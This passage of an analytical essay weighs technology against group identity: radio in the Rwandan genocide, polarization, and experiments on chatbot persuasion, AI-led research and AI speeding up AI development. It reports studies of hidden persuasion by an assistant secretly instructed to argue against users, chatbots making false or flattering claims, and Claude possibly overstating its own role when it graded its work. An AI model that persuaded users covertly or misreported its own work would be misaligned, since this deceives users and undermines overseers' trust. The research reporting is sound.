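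Radio as such was probably not responsible for the violence. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government-owned station that broadcast much milder material, had no detectable effect on it. Court records could mislead if reception influenced who faced trial, so Yanagizawa-Drott checked them against a household survey. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, especially sons, whom the killers targeted more often.

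Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor guide to listening. Studies found that people in Zambia and Kenya took radios with them when they worked in the fields. If Rwandans did the same, many would have listened on hillsides, where the signal was generally better. Rwandans also listened together in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people the news. What villagers heard may therefore have varied much less between villages than the signal did.

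This is a good objection to the precision of the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Random errors in measuring exposure usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps predict its violence. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time with reception included and 64.5 per cent without it. That should lower confidence in the estimate somewhat. But in half the villages the signal covered a tenth of the area or less, so even a real effect would seldom change which of two villages the model predicted to be more violent.

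Other research also gives the radio a smaller part. Danning reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between radio reception and killing when she compared whole communes. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them in person. He adds that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. The Good Authority blog post *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* quotes Straus's view that radio messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence", and notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot disprove it. The estimate is compatible with Straus's view because it compares villages that all lay within that context.

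The true figure may be 5 or 15 per cent. Either way, most of the people who took part would have done so without RTLM, but tens of thousands would not have. Hutu villagers on either side of a hill had much the same loyalties but behaved differently, so the station did more than express existing loyalties. Its effect also varied by place, and was about half as strong in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher, possibly because more people there could read newspapers that were less extreme.

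Local attitudes can reverse the effect of a broadcast. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that once the Nazis were in power, their radio propaganda led more people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

### Why Americans came to dislike the other party

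Hostility between political parties provides a test over a longer period. Surveys measure it by how much higher people rate their own party than other parties on a scale from 0 to 100. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combined 149 surveys from twelve rich countries. In the United States, the gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

Americans' average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, while their rating of their own party barely changed, from 70.7 to 70.1, according to the University of Arizona's figures. In Tajfel's experiments, by contrast, the boys favoured their own side without any sign of hating the other. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that hostility rose again in the 2024 survey.

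Smartphones cannot have started the rise in partisan hostility, as people who doubt their role often point out, but they may have added to it. A chart from the Hoover Institution shows ratings of the other party falling since the late 1980s, some twenty years before the iPhone. It is harder to say whether most of the rise came before the phone. The straight line that best fits Boxell and colleagues' American data climbs about 16 points between 1978 and 2007, out of a total rise of 29 points by 2020, but the survey results do not follow that line closely.

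All twelve countries got the internet and smartphones, but over the whole period hostility fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. It rose in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, though less than in the United States. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* also suggests that most Western democracies may not have become more polarised overall, although dislike of other parties now accounts for more of the gap between how people feel about their own party and about others.

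After 2000, however, hostility rose in ten of the twelve countries, which could have a shared cause such as the internet. It rose faster where party elites had moved further apart, where the non-white share of the population had grown more, and where more private 24-hour news channels had opened, but not where online news had grown most. With only twelve countries, all of these patterns are weak evidence.

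Round-the-clock cable news is also a technology, and in the 1990s it may have helped divide Americans in some of the ways people now blame on phones. If it did, the fact that the division is older than the smartphone does not show that group loyalty caused it without help from media.

### Retribalisation and cultural drift

Technology has also helped shape some of the groups themselves. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials began printing ethnicity on Rwandans' identity cards, which turned a loose distinction between Hutu and Tutsi into an official one. In 1994 militias at roadblocks used the cards to decide whom to kill.

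The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan thought that media shape the kinds of groups people form. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964), he argued that print taught people to read alone, follow one line of thought at a time and see themselves as private individuals. It also gave millions of strangers a common language, and so helped to create nations. Radio and television, he thought, surround people with sound and images that arrive all at once, and involve them constantly in one another's lives, as a village does. McLuhan called this retribalisation. He expected people in this "global village" to quarrel because they would be so closely involved with one another.

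McLuhan's prediction is so loose that almost any change in public life could confirm it, though it does seem to describe X well. The evidence is mostly against his more specific claims. He held that Hitler owed his political existence to radio and public-address systems. But until January 1933 the German government kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast its own political news, and Adena and colleagues found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote in those years. Radio began to help the Nazis only after they took it over. The contrast in Rwanda between RTLM and the milder Radio Rwanda is also evidence against McLuhan, because if the medium mattered more than its content, as he insisted, Radio Rwanda should have had an effect too.

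McLuhan also thought that long experience of print had protected Britain and America from the tribal pull of radio. The weaker effect of RTLM in better-educated communes fits that idea, but Germany was one of the most literate countries in the world when the Nazis took power.

The economist Robin Hanson worries that the world has too few separate tribes. In his account, humanity once lived in thousands of small cultures with different norms. Cultures with harmful norms starved, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours, so better norms tended to spread. Over the past few centuries, trade, travel and mass communication have merged most of these cultures into a few very large ones. Peace and wealth now let a culture survive for generations with norms that would once have ruined it, and norms change faster than competition can eliminate the bad ones. Norms therefore drift, much as genes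 do when natural selection is weak.

Hanson's main example is fertility. A culture whose members have fewer than two children each will shrink, yet nearly every rich society has norms about education, careers and parenting that lead to small families. Hanson expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become a larger share of the population unless something changes. He thinks business practices have largely avoided the problem because companies still compete and fail.

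"Harmful" here means harmful to a culture's survival, and a norm that is harmful in this sense can still be good for the people who live by it. Many women would not give up their careers to help their culture outbreed another. Competition between cultures also used to work through famine and conquest, and a person could reasonably prefer some drift to that. Norms may also be responding to circumstances rather than drifting. People may have smaller families because contraception works, schooling takes longer and there is more to do in the evening. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing many independent cultures, which by Hanson's own account no longer exist.

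McLuhan's tribes and Hanson's merged culture could exist together. An American Democrat and an American Republican may despise each other's parties and still both want a degree, a career and two children. But neither theory gives much support for ranking group identity above technology, because McLuhan thinks media create the tribes and Hanson thinks cultures merged partly because of better transport and communication.

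### Why the ranking depends on where one starts

Group identity may be more a condition that multiplies or blocks technology's effects than a rival to technology. A hypothetical example with four towns shows how this affects the question of which is more powerful. Two of the towns each have a radio station that broadcasts both rumours and advice to get vaccinated, and the other two have no station. In one town of each pair, two groups deeply distrust each other.

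| | Weak division | Strong division |
|---|---|---|
| No radio | 2 attacks a year, 50% vaccinated | 10 attacks a year, 45% vaccinated |
| Radio | 4 attacks a year, 80% vaccinated | 40 attacks a year, 50% vaccinated |

Radio increases violence more where division is strong, adding 30 attacks a year compared with 2 where division is weak. A historian who watched radio arrive in the divided town and a visitor who compared the two towns with radio would both measure something real, but the historian would attribute 30 of the divided town's 40 attacks to radio, while the visitor would attribute 36 of the same 40 to division.

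Division blocks most of radio's effect on vaccination, presumably because half the town distrusts whoever is giving the advice. In the town with neither, radio would raise vaccination by 30 points and division would lower it by only 5, so radio looks far more powerful. In the town with both, switching off the radio would lower vaccination by 5 points and ending the division would raise it by 30, so division looks far more powerful. Both comparisons are correct, so which is more powerful depends on the town and the outcome.

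Evidence rarely covers all four combinations of a technology and a group division, each present or absent. Yanagizawa-Drott could compare divided villages that had radio with divided villages that did not. He could not observe a Rwanda in 1994 that had the radio station RTLM but no division between Hutu and Tutsi, because nobody would have founded the station without that division.

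## Whether AI changes minds more than feeds and loyalties do

RTLM broadcast the same words to every Rwandan within range and could not answer listeners who disagreed, whereas a chatbot can reply to each objection for as long as the other person is willing to continue. That ought to make a chatbot more persuasive than a broadcast or a feed, and since 2025 researchers have run large experiments to measure the difference.

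### In the same class as print

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large AI models are a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and that it is a fundamental mistake to think of them as intelligent agents, as many people do. Print and internet search also help people use others' information by making it available, while markets and bureaucracies do so by condensing it. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about costs and shortages, so a shopper can buy bread without knowing anything about the wheat harvest. Such a summary always leaves something out. The price of coal, for example, may not include the harm from burning it.

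On this view, a large model condenses a huge amount of text and pictures and lets people rearrange it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from.

This puts AI in the same class as the internet, but inventions in that class have had effects of very different sizes. Farrell and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia was a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited, whereas advances in print played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They think their view "increases rather than decreases" AI's potential impact, though they do not claim to know whether it will match that of print.

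Arc Digital's *The Third Algorithm* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It describes chatbots as the third piece of software to change how people deal with information, after Google search and Facebook's news feed, and predicts an impact on that scale even if the technology stops improving. Its prediction that progress would be only gradual has held up poorly. Both accounts treat AI as a source of information, a description that fits less well when AI proves a theorem that nobody had written down.

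### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

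A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. In a follow-up with some of the participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Much of this effect did not depend on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, which moved them by 6.9 points, about two thirds as far as talking with it did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage in the United States for conversation or for messages customised to the reader.

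Customisation did little in Britain either, as giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Ten times more computing power in a model's main training predicted a gain of 1.6 points. How developers refined the model afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The most persuasive tactic was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

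Only 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, and for the March version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised information. The researchers estimate that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

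It isn't clear that the false claims helped persuade anyone. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce two dozen claims in nine minutes.

Preferences between presidential candidates move less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarise experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a model backing either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*,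 report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot backing her, roughly four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

The shifts reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, presumably because fewer voters had made up their minds. Using facts again worked better than most other tactics, and discussing policy worked better than discussing personality. In every country Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots made inaccurate claims more often when they argued for right-wing candidates, although they had been instructed to stick to the facts.

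### Against debaters and canvassers

If a skilled human could persuade people just as well, AI would make persuasion cheaper but not more effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether a human or an AI was writing to them.

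The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI. After the debaters had studied their own transcripts and practised against the AI that beat them, they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than AI did.

Speed and length seem to explain most of AI's advantage over debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When researchers limited AI to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. AI's advantage should therefore shrink wherever people won't read long replies, which includes most places where campaigns look for voters.

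People were also poor at judging whether a persuader had made things up, and their judgments had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people who had taken part five to ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of nearly two points from 15 minutes of typing is still more than most campaign work achieves.

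Getting people to act requires different tactics from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of British adults who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The information-heavy approach that changed opinions most produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An organiser who wants to rouse loyal supporters may therefore gain as much from AI as one who wants to convert opponents.

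Cost strengthens the case for AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost more than £30. A model can hold thousands of such conversations at once for far less, and a small campaign can afford it as easily as a large one. Smaller models can be effective too. In the 2025 experiments, a small, freely available model had an effect of about 6 points, which rose to about 9 when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies.

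### Beside feeds and party labels

The table compares these results with the earlier sections' experiments on party labels and feeds. Cohen's students rated policies from 1 to 7, so the table shows their ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Influence | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nine minutes with a leading chatbot of 2025 | Agreement with a British political statement | 9–12 points |
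| Three exchanges with a chatbot | Preference for Harris or Trump | 2–3 points |
| Learning that one's own party opposes a generous welfare plan | Liberal students' support for the plan | About 19 points |
| Both parties switching from opposition to support | Americans' approval of a military intervention | 12–22 per cent |
| A week with more or fewer hostile posts on X | Warmth towards the other party | 2–2.5 points |
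| Seven weeks with X's algorithm switched on | Share calling the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 5.5 percentage points |

At face value, talking with a chatbot changes minds more than rearranging a feed does, and somewhat less than a party label does. But the rows measure different things. Most people have no firm view on most of the 707 British issues, whereas they have had years to form feelings about a party or about Donald Trump. The two most similar rows in this respect are the chatbots arguing about Trump and Harris and the changed feed on X, and their effects are about the same size.

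The experiments also paid people for their attention. Participants had to read the chatbot's arguments and reply, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). By contrast, people open X without being paid, and they can learn where their party stands in a few seconds.

A single conversation is also a strange thing to compare with a feed someone looks at every day. Repeated conversations might have a much larger effect. Suppose each one moves a person 10 points, 40 per cent of the effect survives a month, and the effects add up. One conversation a month would then eventually keep that person's opinion between 7 and 17 points from where it started. But later conversations might have less effect if people get bored or have already heard the arguments.

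Finally, participants in these experiments heard from a chatbot on only one side. In a real campaign both sides would use chatbots, and the effects of two equally persuasive ones could roughly cancel out, even if each had a large effect in its own experiment. Competition weakens party labels less, because a loyal Democrat who hears Republicans praise a plan has one more reason to dislike it.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

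Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, dealt with several of these problems. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

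The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have changed it by 1 point, a difference that could easily be chance.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. More popular controversies would have come up even less often, since immigration accounted for 0.3 per cent of conversations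 and abortion for 0.04 per cent.

The rarity of the hidden argument only partly explains its small effect, because the researchers estimate that even people who received it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A typical mention was 54 words long, in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open debate. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue received the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded, which is some evidence against the idea that the effects of brief mentions add up.

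Participants were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more customers as it persuaded more people.

If a fifth of voters used one company's assistant and it moved 1 in 100 of those voters from no to yes, support would rise by 0.2 percentage points across the electorate and the margin would change by 0.4. That is enough to worry about in a very close election, but not in most others.

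This experiment also shows how chatbots differ from feeds. X puts political posts in front of people who opened the app for football scores, while a chatbot mostly answers what its user asks. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. This could change if companies have assistants start conversations about the news, or if people begin asking about politics more often. For now, feeds have far more opportunities to influence people who aren't interested in politics.

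Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, also thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon. He worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. That erosion would resemble the clearest political effect of mobile internet, and it would be hard to detect in experiments that change one person's chatbot.

### Choosing a chatbot by party

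Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. If nearly everyone uses the same few models, Democrats and Republicans might again get much of their information from the same sources. If each party has its own models, AI could reflect existing loyalties much as partisan newspapers did. The persuasion experiments can't show which is more likely because the researchers chose the chatbot for the participants.

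Politicians have started to treat chatbots as partisan. Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an executive order to change that, while activists on the left have urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether such attacks make chatbots less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as the benefits of rent control, and had ChatGPT argue the economists' side. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

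Without a warning, ChatGPT persuaded supporters of both parties, and 34 per cent of participants completely reversed their view. With the warning, 22 per cent did, and the average change in opinion was 28 per cent smaller. Participants who read the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have been defending their side rather than ignoring ChatGPT.

Group loyalty therefore weakened AI's influence but left nearly three quarters of it intact. Loyalty could weaken it more outside the experiment, since one short message is mild compared with years of attacks by politicians people trust. The warned participants also had to talk with ChatGPT, whereas some of them would otherwise have switched to a chatbot they liked better.

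Chatbots can also reduce hostility between parties, at least briefly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans found three minutes of talking about immigration with a human supporter of the other party as unpleasant as nearly ten minutes of contemplating their own death. When a chatbot played the supporter, the conversation was as unpleasant as five minutes of contemplating death. Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a chatbot posing as a typical Republican then rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot.

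The chatbots exaggerated both parties' views, but Democrats were so mistaken about Republican opinion on the environment that even the exaggerated version made their picture of it more accurate. In a later study, most of the increase in warmth disappeared within a week.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's party and its opinions each affect polarization. The 1,983 participants chose an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. A chatbot of their own party that agreed with them did the least to narrow the gap between their feelings about the two parties. Compared with that chatbot, one of the other party that agreed with them narrowed the gap by 5.3 points more. One of their own party that disagreed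 narrowed it by 3.1 points more, mostly by making them cooler towards their own party. Nearly all of these differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least a month later.

None of these chatbots changed participants' own opinions on the issue. Cohen's students followed their party on an unfamiliar welfare plan, but party labels and chatbots both seem to have a much harder time moving people who have picked a subject they care about.

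Kim and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so they cannot tell whether the agreeable chatbot made people more partisan or just failed to make them less so. This matters because an agreeable chatbot of one's own party is roughly what someone would get by choosing an assistant for its politics. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so people may be less likely to choose the chatbots that would do the most to soften group loyalty.

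### Chatbots as companions

In all but one of these experiments, people argued with a stranger. Friends can be unusually persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over debaters may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening might eventually have that kind of influence too.

Some people are attached to chatbots. Arc Digital describes users who say they are in love with one, and others who felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, whose tone seemed different. These stories don't show how common such attachment is. If daily AI companionship spreads as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, many people will have a confidant that a company can change overnight.

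An assistant built by Velez and colleagues provides weak early evidence on whether trust makes hidden persuasion more effective. Participants' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first four weeks. Hidden persuasion later moved those who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance. Both effects are tiny, but four weeks of paid tasks such as planning trips gave participants little chance to form a close relationship with the assistant.

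AI companions may do more to confirm opinions than to change them. Arc Digital complains that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, whether about alternative medicine or a billion-dollar business idea. A companion like that would leave its user's loyalties unchanged or strengthen them, and a study that counted only changed minds would not measure its influence.

AI might also replace human company, as phones may have done for teenagers, or it might make human company easier. Lira Luttges and colleagues found slight evidence that it makes human company easier. They asked participants to choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party and contemplating their own death for three minutes. After five minutes with a chatbot from that party, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs.

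## Whether AI that does the work differs in kind from tools that carry messages

In the persuasion experiments AI only talks, and as a talker it looks like a strong rival to feeds and broadcasts but nothing like an industrial revolution. People who expect AI to change society more than phones or the internet did are usually thinking of the programs it writes, the analyses it runs and, lately, the theorems it proves. Their argument has four premises:

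1. Communication technologies change who learns what from whom, but leave the thinking and the doing to people.
2. AI does a growing share of both.
3. That share includes research, which improves AI itself and other technologies.
4. Obstacles elsewhere slow the resulting change but do not cancel it.

If all four hold, AI has more capacity to change society than phones or the internet, because it adds to the thinking and work done in the world, while phones and the internet mostly moved the results around. The only nurse in a village clinic, for example, can phone a hospital for advice, but the phone doesn't give the hospital more doctors, and a doctor who is talking to the nurse isn't treating anyone else. Software that could diagnose as well as the doctor would be like an extra doctor in every clinic.

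### What the internet did for research

Scientists had the internet before almost anyone else, so research is a good place to test the claim that the internet left the thinking to people. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) studied Bitnet, a network that began linking universities in 1981. After universities connected, their electrical engineers wrote about 40 per cent more papers with colleagues elsewhere, and middle-ranking universities gained most. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited blog readers to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. By Michael Nielsen's count in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), 27 people wrote 800 comments in 37 days and found the core of a proof. People did all the mathematics, though they might never have done it working separately.

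Some internet tools do more than carry messages. A search engine determines which pages a scientist reads first, and SETI@home, launched in 1999, used idle home computers to search radio-telescope data for signals from other civilisations. But people had specified every step of the signal search in advance.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that discoveries have become harder to make. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. One might expect discoveries to have become easier if better communication had multiplied the world's research capacity. But the finding doesn't prove that the internet contributed little, because research productivity might have fallen faster without it.

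The premise about communication is therefore roughly true, but it doesn't show that AI can transform society more. Print also left the thinking to people, yet Farrell and colleagues credit it with a part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. A technology that only carries messages can still change what billions of people know, want and do. The case for AI has to rest on how much work it does and how much that work is worth.

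### Problems that people had not solved

The clearest evidence that AI can do intellectual work comes from mathematics. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, for tasks ranging from graphics to AI. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns, so doubling n makes the job eight times as large. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true limit to be 2.

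In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, which means that doubling the width and height of very large matrices makes the work about 4.8 times as large. Several mathematicians soon proved the same bound in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains OpenAI's method for other specialists. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The proof shows that a better method could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it was smaller than another theorem allows, which is a contradiction. Maier (2026) describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

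Most specialists did not expect the answer, so this result fits badly with Farrell and colleagues' description of large models as a way of rearranging information that people have already gathered. But as Maier points out, the result will not change practical computing, since it concerns how the amount of computation grows for enormous matrices. Although the result strongly supports claims about what AI can do, it provides almost no evidence of an effect on society.

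In September an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had given only a 60 per cent chance that AI would help solve one of these problems by 2040. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI dated the start of the effort to 1 September and announced the proof a week later. Questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians overshadowed the announcement. If the model drew on such research, people did a larger share of the thinking than the result alone suggests.

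Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check it once somebody has written it in a formal language. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that nobody had formalised, after a sign error was found. Mistakes in most jobs are harder to find than errors in a proof.

### Code and research inside Anthropic

AI companies were early to hand ordinary work to AI. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites Anthropic's filing with American securities regulators. According to the filing, the company's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

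This doesn't show a 45-fold gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold figure for the second quarter and calls even that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A model that writes long programs will score well even if shorter ones would have done the job better. The share of code written by AI is more informative, though it doesn't include the work of deciding what to build.

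Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which means roughly that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. It put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it.

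The measurement is a little circular. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. If Claude tends to overstate its own role, both steps would raise the score. But the same bias would have been present in February, so it can't easily explain such a steep rise.

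### Choosing the next experiment

Much of research is deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The model under test reads a problem and describes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model studies the result and designs the next experiment. The eight problems come from AI development and include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

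Jaffe and Sherburn recruited a strong comparison group of 24 researchers, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the field before starting. They then compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each problem. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

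The efficiency with which the best models reach a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of speeding up.

Every problem in the test also came with a quick and accurate score, which real research rarely has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, an earlier model's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who could see the score. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance.

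The AI submissions also lacked originality, though this weakness may not be specific to machines. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of them by how new their ideas were, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods, so the test can't show that AI is worse at inventing. The models were worse at the basic habit of checking how much a result varied by chance. The best experts measured this, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out.

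People had also chosen all eight problems, and finding a problem worth solving may be the hardest part of research. An internal Anthropic experiment came slightly closer to testing that skill because it used difficult moments in real research sessions, although a person had set the overall direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of the next step held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

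### AI that speeds up AI

Earlier technologies in this comparison did little of the work of designing their successors. The engineers who built the iPhone 5 surely used an iPhone 4, but mostly to communicate with each other. If AI does a large share of AI research, each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation into whether AI had begun to speed up AI development at Anthropic. METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would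 stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how they reached their conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the doubling unsurprising and thinks AI could be improving itself without human help within a year or so. Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in progress followed by continued progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

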